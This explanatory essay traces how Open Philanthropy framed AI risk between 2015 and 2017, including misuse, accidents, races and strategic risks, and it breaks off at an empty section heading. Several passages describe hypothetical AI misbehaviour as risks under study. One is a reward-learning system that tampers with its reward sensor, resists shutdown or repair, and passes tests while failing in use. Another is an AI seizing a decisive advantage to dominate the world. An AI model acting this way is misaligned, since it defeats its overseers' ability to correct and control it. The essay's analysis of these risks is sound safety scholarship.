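# Misuse, power shifts and AI races in Open Philanthropy's early case for funding work on AI risk

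## What was Open Philanthropy, and what did it decide about AI in 2016?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that advised two wealthy donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on where their money would do the most good. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence a major priority, when few philanthropists spent anything on them. Its staff explained why in a handful of public documents between 2015 and 2017.

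Much of Open Philanthropy's reasoning depended on the difference between an AI system that fails and a person who misuses one that works. If a spam filter throws away a job offer, it has failed, because neither its builders nor its users wanted that, and a better filter would solve the problem. But if a swindler has a chatbot write a convincing letter from somebody's bank, the chatbot has worked properly, and a better one would only make the letter more convincing.

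### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of any size. Four years later they met Tuna and Moskovitz, who were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures. Moskovitz had made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the organisation to that meeting, which led to a joint project named GiveWell Labs. The project's aim was to work out what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund, in any field and anywhere in the world.

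In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant open to many possible causes and open about its reasoning. He added that the new name was only a brand, with a logo and a website, and that everyone who worked under it still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. This is why the earliest of the AI documents appeared on GiveWell's site.

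Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) gave as one reason that Open Philanthropy did far more debatable work than GiveWell, and he did not want to endanger GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial research. The new company employed staff and recommended grants, while Good Ventures or similar vehicles provided the money. Tuna and Moskovitz sat on its board. The organisation dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019 and had directed more than $4 billion by mid-2025.

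Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it was also raising large sums from donors other than the foundation Good Ventures, but many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy was just another name for Good Ventures. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), this had once been a fair assumption, because for most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as Good Ventures' outsourced staff.

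### How it chose causes

Most donors start from a cause they already care about. Open Philanthropy treated the choice of cause as the most important decision a donor makes, and it compared causes on three criteria:

- **Importance:** how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- **Neglectedness:** how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, on the view that a dollar goes further where fewer others are giving.
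- **Tractability:** how much additional funding could do to bring about progress.

Open Philanthropy also took an approach to risk that it called hits-based giving. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that the organisation would fund work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value, meaning the possible benefit multiplied by its probability, was high enough. It would therefore rate a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths no higher than an equally expensive one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It suspected that in philanthropy a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

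A speculative danger from a future technology could never have met GiveWell's standard of evidence, but it could do well under Open Philanthropy's criteria if someone could argue that the danger was large, that few people were working on it and that money would help.

### The 2015 investigation

Staff had talked about AI informally for several years before writing anything systematic. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August without a named author, was what the organisation called a shallow investigation, a brief overview written in a fixed amount of time to help it decide which subjects deserved more research. The work had stopped for a while when staff learned of a conference on the same subject, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They attended the conference and then resumed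 the work.

The investigation covered both intentional misuse and catastrophic accidents, and it described a very small field. Two of the better-known groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and Open Philanthropy added a grant of its own to that programme. Staff also looked for sophisticated arguments, including from senior computer scientists, that the risks were not worth preparing for, and found what they read largely unconvincing. They called many aspects of the risks highly uncertain, and concluded that, given the stakes, the uncertainty was itself a reason to prepare.

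In an earlier update on global catastrophic risks, its term for dangers large enough to damage human welfare worldwide, Open Philanthropy had put hiring a biosecurity specialist first and left AI in a second tier with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. In September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that AI had moved up and that Open Philanthropy was considering a full-time hire. In its plans for 2016, Open Philanthropy assigned Daniel Dewey to the cause full-time, with significant help from Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead. Dewey had previously worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

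### Transformative AI and the 10% forecast

Karnofsky then defended the choice publicly in two blog posts in May 2016. One of them, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), dealt only with what kind of AI the organisation had in mind and how soon it might arrive. He defined transformative AI there as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

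That definition leaves much to judgment, so Karnofsky also listed three developments that would each probably qualify. AI systems might become able to do all the work human scientists do in developing another technology that transforms the world. They might become able to perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or a technology made of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself transform the world. None of the three requires a machine to be conscious or to do everything a person can. Karnofsky wanted the looser term because a system that was superhuman in only a few fields, such as science, could still change the world and be dangerous.

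Luke Muehlhauser, another member of staff, found that most people who met the definition underestimated the scale of the change it described, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

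Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% and called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce a figure of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would produce a figure of at least 1%.

Karnofsky gave surveys of experts limited weight in arriving at the 10% figure. The survey he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both inside his window, but he suspected that the respondents had answered more or less off the cuff. He also learned little from estimates of when computers would match the processing power of a human brain.

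He relied instead on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all early in their careers and close friends of his. They worked with three other researchers to draw up a list of core open problems, meaning kinds of human reasoning that AI research had not yet reproduced. The list was not obviously long. Many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions or be solved by further work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances in AI. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

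This was thin public evidence, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The conversations were undocumented, the list was unpublished, and he did not expect to convince an outsider. A month earlier, in his essay on hits-based giving, he had warned that the organisation would sometimes act on views it could not fully justify in writing. He said that a longer and more varied list of problems, or more pessimistic advisers, would have lowered his 10% estimate. To show that he did not assign 10% to everything he could not rule out, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years at no more than 5%.

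As of late 2026, half of that period has passed and the forecast looks cautious. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the forecast had felt very bold when the organisation made it, but that such early views now seemed accurate or even conservative.

### A bet of staff time

Karnofsky announced the decision in the other May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the previous year's investigation. He went through the three criteria in turn, and based AI's importance on the definition and the forecast. If a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 20 years, and could end in global catastrophe through misuse or accident, then more was at stake than in any of the US policy causes the organisation had studied, even after a heavy discount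 for uncertainty. Without the forecast, he wrote, AI would still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority.

On neglectedness, he pointed out that AI research was large and growing but very little of it concerned the risks, and that the few groups studying them had little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

Tractability had long been his main doubt. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then the methods of 2016 might be so obsolete that work on their safety would be useless. He had changed his mind for two reasons. He now took seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, in which case the objection is much weaker. He had also come to think that some technical problems were worth working on regardless of when it arrived. He thought philanthropists were unusually good at supporting the slow growth of research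 fields, and that more people with the right training would be useful even if the first projects failed.

Open Philanthropy mostly committed its senior staff's time. Karnofsky called AI a larger "bet" for 2016 than any other focus area. He was referring to staff time, which was scarcer than money, and not necessarily to funding. Few grants were ready to make, which would normally have counted against a cause, since he preferred those where money could go out without much work. But he judged that a year of groundwork would put the organisation in a much better position to find good AI grants later. For criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, by contrast, the organisation expected to make at least $10 million in grants each in 2016. Karnofsky promised a formal review of the AI work in about a year.

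Before writing, Karnofsky had tested the plan on people likely to object. He and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with established academics or senior staff at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and came away slightly more confident. This is only modest support for the plan, because most of the researchers had given the subject little thought, and a few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk. Karnofsky also listed as one of his reservations that his close advisers and the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, might have formed an echo chamber around him.

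A year later Dewey, by then the program officer in charge of the work, described its progress to the same community in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). Unlike the earlier documents, the talk explained how the organisation was carrying out a decision it had already made. Dewey put the forecast at more than 10% by 2036, and gave a fixed year so that the date would not move later each time someone repeated the claim. AI still took up a lot of senior staff time. Few other funders had arrived, and researchers had been easier to interest than expected, so he now rated tractability towards the high end of the original range. The organisation had also begun to ask whether its AI work would still be useful if AI with roughly human abilities arrived within 20 years.

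Dewey said the plan was to build up fields of people who would think about these problems full-time. He had two fields in mind, and the division between them was different from Karnofsky's division between misuse and accidents.

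## How did its documents of 2015 to 2017 divide the risks?

Open Philanthropy divided the risks of advanced AI differently in each of three documents from 2015 to 2017. In 2015 its staff listed the loss of control over AI systems alongside threats to peace, security and privacy. In May 2016 Karnofsky divided the risks into misuse, accidents and "other risks". In 2017 Dewey divided them into strategic risks and misalignment risks. The danger that an AI system will not do what its makers want appears in all three documents and changes little except in name. Most of the changes concern what people might do with powerful AI or do to one another to get it first.

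Karnofsky gave misuse its own category in 2016 but mentioned racing in a single sentence, as something that could make accidents more likely. Only Dewey's later talk put AI races and misuse under one heading.

### Loss of control, and peace, security and privacy

The opening summary of GiveWell's 2015 investigation gives examples of both misuse and accidents. As misuse, someone could turn AI into a weapon or a tool of social control. As an accident, someone could create an extremely powerful agent whose values conflicted with humanity's interests. The body of the document discusses the accident risk first, under "Loss of control of advanced agents", and then misuse, under "Peace, security, and privacy".

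An agent, in this sense, is a system that considers possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and picks one with a high score. Staff took much of their argument about agents from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom argued that AI might advance very quickly from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, and that an agent with the wrong goal might then cause human extinction. In one of his examples, a factory's AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Staff thought this specific scenario unlikely, but used it to illustrate a more general failure, in which a capable agent with a harmless-looking goal takes resources that people need. This could happen even if the agent understood what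 people wanted, because it would pursue the flawed goal its programmers had actually written.

They had several reasons for taking this seriously. Humans seem to dominate other species because of an advantage in intelligence that may be small on an absolute scale, so a machine with a similar advantage over humans might come to dominate them. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because it has to do only a few things, in a limited range of conditions. Nobody knew how to show the same for a system that learns from experience, runs much faster than human thought and works in many different settings. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, added that a machine with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and can correct itself, but a machine that has learned the wrong values may never get evidence of the mistake.

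Staff also described weak points in this argument. People could lose control in this way only if the AI had very broad abilities and acted as an agent, and narrower systems might transform the world before anyone built such an AI. A system with a bad goal might satisfy it harmlessly, for instance by hacking itself to set its reward to the maximum. It was also unclear how fast AI would go from below human ability to above it. Chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

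The section on peace, security and privacy mostly lists three examples. In the shorter term, governments could use machine learning to analyse the vast amounts of surveillance data they collect. Cyberattacks might become a military or terrorist threat, especially as more everyday devices went online. AI that surpassed people at planning, persuasion, programming or research could be a powerful tool for any government or organisation that had it.

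A footnote quotes Steinhardt on cyberattacks. He imagined a small group using AI to hack internet-connected cars and other devices and turn them into weapons, which might quickly give it a decisive military advantage. Because the group could be small, defenders would struggle to see the attack coming. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly by restricting the materials, but AI needs no particular raw material, so Steinhardt expected its spread to be very hard to control. Even a shortage of computers might not stop the attackers, since they could run their software on hijacked ones. The largest network of hijacked computers at the time had covered 30 million machines.

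In the third example, an advanced system might improve or even automate the management and strategy of a country's armed forces. Staff distinguished this from the more familiar prospect of autonomous weapons. If one country expected a rival to develop such a system, the expectation alone might unsettle relations between them, including nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Dario Amodei, another of the advisers and then a research scientist at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, suggested that this might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address.

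Staff then observed that the organisations most active in the field, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, had not made this class of scenarios a major focus. These scenarios had received less analysis and debate than loss of control, but seemed potentially as important. According to a footnote, that paragraph was based on a conversation with Amodei, who reviewed and approved it. The judgement that the two classes might matter equally therefore rested, in public at least, on one adviser's opinion. He may well have been right, but a reader in 2015 had almost no sources to check it against. On loss of control, staff could cite Bostrom's book, a public exchange among its critics and defenders, and notes of a conversation with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook.

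Staff also wrote far less about peace, security and privacy (about 250 words, excluding footnotes) than about loss of control (more than 1,000). With help from Amodei and Steinhardt, they picked out five areas of technical research, all meant to reduce unintended consequences.

Karnofsky's own history probably contributed to the imbalance, because he had spent eight years, on and off, arguing about one of the two dangers. He first heard about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match human values, from MIRI's supporters in 2007, and he published a long list of objections to MIRI in 2012. He later explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had assumed experts must have strong counterarguments they were not bothering to make. He gave up that assumption when *Superintelligence* appeared, Russell agreed that the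 problem existed and the critics produced nothing he found compelling. By early 2015 he thought the problem was real. Misuse plays no part in his account of how he changed his mind.

The investigation gave some attention to security. According to Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015), staff asked Eckersley whether any computer security research that seemed unimportant in the near term might become important once AI was much more advanced, and might need decades of work to be ready. At the end of the investigation, staff also left questions for later, two of which concerned misuse. One was what policy research or advocacy could do to reduce the risk that people would turn AI into a weapon. The other was how large the risk of intentional misuse was compared with the risk of losing control.

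A short paragraph mentions two further concerns that staff had not examined closely: unemployment caused by technology, and the legal and moral standing of AI agents.

### Misuse, accidents and other risks

Staff later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that a 2016 post had superseded the 2015 investigation. Coefficient Giving keeps a copy of the investigation online with a note that it has since updated its thinking. In the May 2016 post that made the case for AI as a priority, Karnofsky dropped both old headings and sorted the risks by how the harm would occur.

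In his account of misuse, transformative AI might enable or speed up the invention of one or more enormously powerful technologies, which could serve authoritarians, terrorists or "other power-seeking individuals or institutions". This category includes both a dictator who wants to stay in power forever and a terrorist who wants a new kind of weapon. Most of the 2015 examples were more direct, with a government or an attacker using the AI itself to watch people, break into computers or plan a war.

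Karnofsky thought that if AI sufficiently sped up a powerful enough technology, the potential damage from misuse would be nearly limitless, and the effects on the world might be permanent. He did not estimate how likely this was.

He also warned against letting misuse scenarios dominate our thinking about the consequences of AI, any more than we would with another powerful technology. This warning was about AI as a whole, whose effects he expected to be mostly good, including faster medical diagnosis, safer roads and personalised education. It did not rank misuse below accidents. Elsewhere in the post he put both in the group with the highest stakes, and wrote that he was particularly interested in frameworks for minimising misuse.

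He explained accident risks at greater length. He expected AI systems to pursue goals more effectively as they became more capable, but also in ways that people would find unexpected and hard to understand. Some of this behaviour could be harmful. Programmers might formally specify a goal different from the one they intended. A system might also fail to notice that its circumstances had changed, and many of the most capable systems of 2016 handled such changes poorly.

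He illustrated the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behavior earns it the highest numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had used this method to build a program that played Atari video games very well, with the game's score as the reward. A more capable system with access to the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, fix the reading at the maximum, and then avoid being switched off or repaired for as long as possible. This would be a correct solution mathematically, but not what the designers wanted. The system might discover it only after becoming quite sophisticated and seeing a great deal of real-world data, so it could pass every test and still fail in use.

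Karnofsky wrote about racing only once in the post, after explaining that safeguards may be difficult and slow to put in place. He added that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful AI systems might not take sufficient precautions. He did not say whether the institutions were companies or governments, and he treated the race only as a cause of accidents.

The worst result would be one or more highly intelligent systems pursuing a bad goal with nobody able to check them. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, but perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He thought the idea of such an accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. People he had spoken to disagreed widely about the size of the risk, and he could imagine changing his mind significantly in the next year or so.

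Karnofsky's low estimate took into account that people would take measures to prevent such an accident. A race would make them less likely to take those measures, so the single sentence on racing matters more to the estimate than its length suggests, though Karnofsky did not make this connection.

"Other risks" were those that might follow from the widespread use of AI even if nobody misused it and nothing malfunctioned. His main example was automation. AI might take over driving, various kinds of manufacturing and much other paid work, and although the overall effects could be highly positive, they could also greatly increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He gave three reasons why Open Philanthropy would probably pay less attention to this:

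- Economic disruption was relatively likely to develop gradually, which would give society chances to respond.
- The damage would be less extreme, and in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
- The problem was somewhat less neglected than misuse or accidents.

He called this ranking tentative and wrote that it could easily change.

Karnofsky added that all of these risks could grow if AI improved relatively rapidly and unexpectedly, because society would have less opportunity to anticipate them, prepare and adapt. This might happen if a small number of conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general applications. He did not go through the classes one by one, but governments, for example, would have less time to build defences against a newly invented weapon, and engineers would have less time to find the flaws in a system before anyone used it. The effect is larger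 still for economic disruption, since sudden progress would remove his first reason for ranking it lower. The 2015 summary had made a similar point about surprisingly rapid progress that left society underprepared.

The post used some of the 2015 material elsewhere. It gave surveillance and robotic warfare as examples of developments that could be very important without amounting to transformative AI. Karnofsky suggested that nearer-term questions, such as how to minimise the misuse of surveillance and drones, could be starting points for thinking about the larger problem. He did not mention nuclear deterrence or automated military strategy, which Amodei had described nine months earlier as possibly one of the most serious and understudied subjects.

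The word "strategic" appears several times, describing work rather than a risk. Karnofsky wanted institutions to study "strategic and policy considerations", meaning how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in different scenarios. He put research into misuse under this heading and technical research under accidents. Open Philanthropy was still at an early stage in both areas, working with its technical advisers on a list of the most important technical challenges and having initial conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about most.

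### Strategic risks and misalignment risks

Dewey began his 2017 talk with the Industrial Revolution. Before it, people relied on traditional fuels such as wood, but by its end these supplied only a very small part of humanity's energy. He expected AI to bring a comparable shift, so that most of people's influence over the world might one day pass through AI systems. Both of his classes of risk follow from this. People might fight over that influence or use it badly, or the systems might not reliably do what people wanted.

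Dewey defined strategic risks as those caused by how the world's most influential actors react to the prospect of transformative AI, and by how they choose to use it. If AI was going to account for most of humanity's influence, countries and industries could use it to gain ground on one another. He thought there was a strong chance that, as they noticed this, pre-emptive conflict would follow, or arms races and development races between governments or companies. These could begin before anyone had transformative AI, as long as the actors believed that it was coming and that somebody else might get it.

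Misuse now belonged to the same class. Dewey used the term for the possibility that a government or company with a really strong advantage in AI might use it against the interests of most people and change how resources and rights were distributed. His description is narrower than Karnofsky's in one respect, because it covers actors who are already powerful and become more so, and leaves out terrorists. The possibility that a single hostile actor could cause immense harm came up only afterwards, when someone asked whether AI researchers should publish their work openly. Dewey replied that this fear was a reason to be more closed, while the fear that a small group would take too much influence was a reason to be more open, but he did not think such a simple analysis could settle the question.

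In the talk, racing was therefore both a strategic risk in itself and something that made accidents more likely, because a developer can't use the same resources for both safety and racing.

Misalignment risks arise when people can build very influential AI systems but cannot make them reliably pursue the objectives their operators intend. This is close to what Karnofsky had called accident risk, though "accident" refers to an event rather than to the flaw already in the system. Dewey illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda altered so that an image-recognition system would misclassify it. He explained that the example was not the whole problem, but that it showed how a system trained to classify pictures as people do could still give an answer no person would.

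Dewey named two priorities for research on misalignment. The first, reward learning, is the attempt to have systems learn what people want by interacting with them, because most of what people care about is harder to measure than a bank balance. The second, reliability, means making sure that a system does not behave very differently in situations absent from its training. Some researchers had told Open Philanthropy that such problems would be solved in the ordinary course of making AI useful, and others that work on them was already overdue. Most held views somewhere in between. Dewey was highly uncertain, and did not repeat Karnofsky's guess that a catastrophic accident was not very likely.

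The talk did not list economic disruption as a class of risk. When someone asked about employment, Dewey treated it as a strategic question. He did not know whether job losses, for instance among truck drivers, or the arrival of autonomous weapons could cause governments to react dramatically to AI in the short term, and he wanted to fund people to find out. Karnofsky, by contrast, had been concerned with the harm to workers.

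Dewey discussed strategic risks first because, he said, the effective altruism community had historically emphasised them less. The 2015 remark about MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and Karnofsky's account of how he came to care about AI also suggest this. But the emphasis was already changing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists technical AI safety and AI strategy as separate core areas of research. Dewey had worked at the institute, and Open Philanthropy was funding it by the time he spoke. He may have borrowed the distinction from the institute, though he did not say so.

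### What changed, and what nobody explained

Staff described the risk of conflict between states in 2015 and passed on Amodei's view that it might be among the most serious dangers. Karnofsky left it out in 2016, and Dewey brought it back in 2017 as pre-emptive conflict. Karnofsky may have left it out because it did not fit his categories of misuse and accidents. If one country attacks another because it fears the other's future AI, nobody has yet misused an AI system or had an accident with one. He could have put it under "other risks", but he used that category almost entirely for the economy.

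The most likely reason for Dewey's division is that he was planning which fields of experts to fund. Research on misalignment needed people trained in machine learning, while research on races, conflict and misuse needed people who understood geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology as well as AI. Karnofsky had already separated the two kinds of work in 2016, and Dewey in effect turned that into a separation between two kinds of risk. This is an inference, since neither discussed the change.

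The new terms did not replace the old ones throughout the organisation. In December 2017, some months after Dewey's talk, Karnofsky spoke at a GiveWell event in San Francisco, and GiveWell published the transcript as *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018). He again described two dangers. He said it would be really bad if a country such as North Korea were the first to develop or deploy superhuman AI, because of the military implications, and that any AI that people designed or deployed incautiously could cause a global catastrophe by accident. These are recognisably the misuse and accident risks from 2016, although the worry about who develops or deploys the technology first is new.

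Some of this variation is unsurprising, since Open Philanthropy's staff later wrote that it had no institutional view on AI. Karnofsky had called the opinions in his 2016 post fairly, but not perfectly, representative of his colleagues'. But he never wrote why he had set aside Amodei's warning, and he did not define "the wrong hands". Dewey's test, whether a use of AI benefits most people, also leaves open who would decide.

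The documents also left unanswered how the risks compared in size, a question staff had postponed in 2015. Karnofsky said how severe misuse could be but not how likely it was, and he gave only a rough impression that the likelihood of catastrophic accidents was not high. Dewey gave no estimate for either of his classes. These documents therefore don't show which danger Open Philanthropy thought was larger, or whether it had reached a view.

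The table shows where each document places the main dangers.

| Danger | GiveWell, 2015 | Karnofsky, May 2016 | Dewey, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system does harm that nobody intended | Loss of control of advanced agents | Accident risk | Misalignment risk |
| A government or company uses AI to gain or abuse power | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse risk | Strategic risk |
| Terrorists use AI | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse risk | No clear place |
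| States come into conflict over the prospect of AI | Peace, security, and privacy | Absent | Strategic risk |
| Developers or states race | Absent | One sentence, under accident risk | Strategic risk that also makes accidents likelier |
| AI takes over paid work | Listed but not examined | Other risks | Discussed only in answer to a question |

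## How did other funders and thinkers of the time describe these dangers?

Others had divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents before Open Philanthropy did. Bostrom had named both in a grant summary by mid-2015, and the founders of OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, did so that December. Open Philanthropy mostly changed the emphasis. Karnofsky treated misuse as a possible global catastrophe even if no single AI project ever pulled far ahead of the others, and he gave lower priority to harms that would probably arrive gradually.

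### Bostrom on a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if one AI project got far ahead of all its rivals. A large enough lead would give it what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The project could then create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) had defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. The definition does not depend on how well that power is used, so an elected world government would qualify, as would a global dictatorship or a single dominant AI.

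A group could have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom's main example was the United States after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It proposed international control of atomic energy instead of trying to conquer its rivals. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council. It is doubtful that the American monopoly was ever decisive, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany.

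Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back from using a decisive advantage. Few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the other 25. An AI might value additional resources as much as those it already had, and it would not necessarily contain rival factions. He therefore thought an AI more likely than a human government to use such an advantage. But he also expected superintelligence to weaken human restraint, because a government that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would be far more tempted than the Americans were in 1946.

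In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took seriously the possibility that people would use AI to rule the world, but most of the book is about how to get a superintelligent system to do what its developers want. He thought this would need new methods, while ordinary management could mostly handle the separate problem of getting developers to do what their sponsors want. He proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, but he wrote much less about how anyone would hold whoever developed it first to this principle.

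Readers disagreed about whether a small group could outcompete the rest of the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, they discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to do so. One participant thought this far too demanding, because the team could steal wealth or concentrate on a narrow target such as other countries' armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate such a productive firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump in AI's abilities could produce a decisive advantage. If AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But he thought such a jump unlikely,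 and without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Karnofsky's idea of misuse does not depend on the outcome of this argument, because a dictator or a terrorist group could misuse AI catastrophically even if several countries had equally good AI. This makes his version easier to believe, but it is also vaguer. Bostrom could describe step by step how a lead might turn into world domination, while Karnofsky left open which technologies he had in mind.

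### The Future of Life Institute's letter and grants

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 with 79 participants, and then published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter had 8,600 signatures by the end of the year, according to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk said he was persuaded to give $10 million because so many leading researchers called AI safety important.

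It was less clear what the signatories had agreed to. A linked document of research priorities covered everything from unemployment to the control of superintelligent machines, so a researcher could sign without being worried about the most extreme dangers. GiveWell's staff noticed this in their 2015 investigation. They argued that if the signatories supported work on the loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and that if they didn't, they had probably failed to think about it, which was also a reason for concern. Because this argument reaches the same conclusion whether or not the signatories supported such work, their signatures are weak evidence for it. The letter did show that prominent researchers no longer minded being publicly associated with the subject.

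The institute then invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's money. The call for proposals, which the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) reproduces, suggested topics in several fields:

- **Computer science:** how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure that the specification itself has no harmful consequences, how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system, and how to keep it under human control once it is running.
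- **Law and ethics:** who is liable for what an autonomous system does, whether to ban some autonomous weapons, and how to protect privacy as AI gets better at interpreting surveillance data.
- **Economics:** how to forecast changes in the labour market, and how a society with little employment could flourish.
- **AI policy:** which policies are worth studying, at what level of government or industry, and whether anyone could verify and enforce compliance with them.

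The institute expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy. It wanted policy research to come from new centres, which could receive up to $1.5 million each, rather than from the smaller projects.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total, more than 16 times the amount available. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners, who were to receive about $7 million, including a contribution from Open Philanthropy. In a later review, Open Philanthropy counted six of the 37 as policy or strategy projects. It thought it would probably not have funded those six directly, though it had looked at them only briefly.

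The largest award was $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy, which Bostrom proposed to set up jointly at Oxford and Cambridge. It was more than four times the size of the next largest, $342,727 for Stuart Russell's work on teaching AI systems what people want. Policy and strategy therefore received a substantial share of the money despite having few of the winning projects.

Bostrom's summary of the centre, in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, divides the dangers in nearly the same way as Karnofsky. Bostrom warned of dangers both from "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments and from the unprecedented capability of the technology itself. The institute announced the award a month before GiveWell's investigation appeared and ten months before Karnofsky's posts. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed first-round applications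 with help from Amodei, who also sat on the selection panel. Dewey, who had not yet joined Open Philanthropy, helped the institute run the competition. Open Philanthropy's staff very likely knew of Bostrom's proposal, although the distinction is simple enough that Karnofsky could have arrived at it independently.

The programme brought computer scientists, lawyers and economists into a field that had consisted mostly of a few small institutes, but it was weak on questions of power. The call's "security" heading covered outsiders tampering with a system, so a government using its own surveillance system against its citizens would not have counted as a security problem, though it might have come under privacy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to accelerate and the next is to steer. The comparison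 works well for accidents but doesn't address who should steer.

None of the winners' public summaries was mainly about a race between AI developers or countries. The nearest was probably Heather Roff's project on what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should mean, for which she planned a public database of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the institute also helped publish a separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which warned that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with them. This was a race to build a particular kind of weapon, not a race for AI as a general source of power. More than 20,000 people signed the letter.

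The institute later gave the political scientist Allan Dafoe a separate grant of $276,000 for work closer to that subject. His proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), covered Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, and whether countries could verify one another's compliance with AI agreements. Dafoe wrote that avoiding the worst risks would require new institutions, and that very few academics had worked on designing them.

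### OpenAI and the case for spreading AI widely

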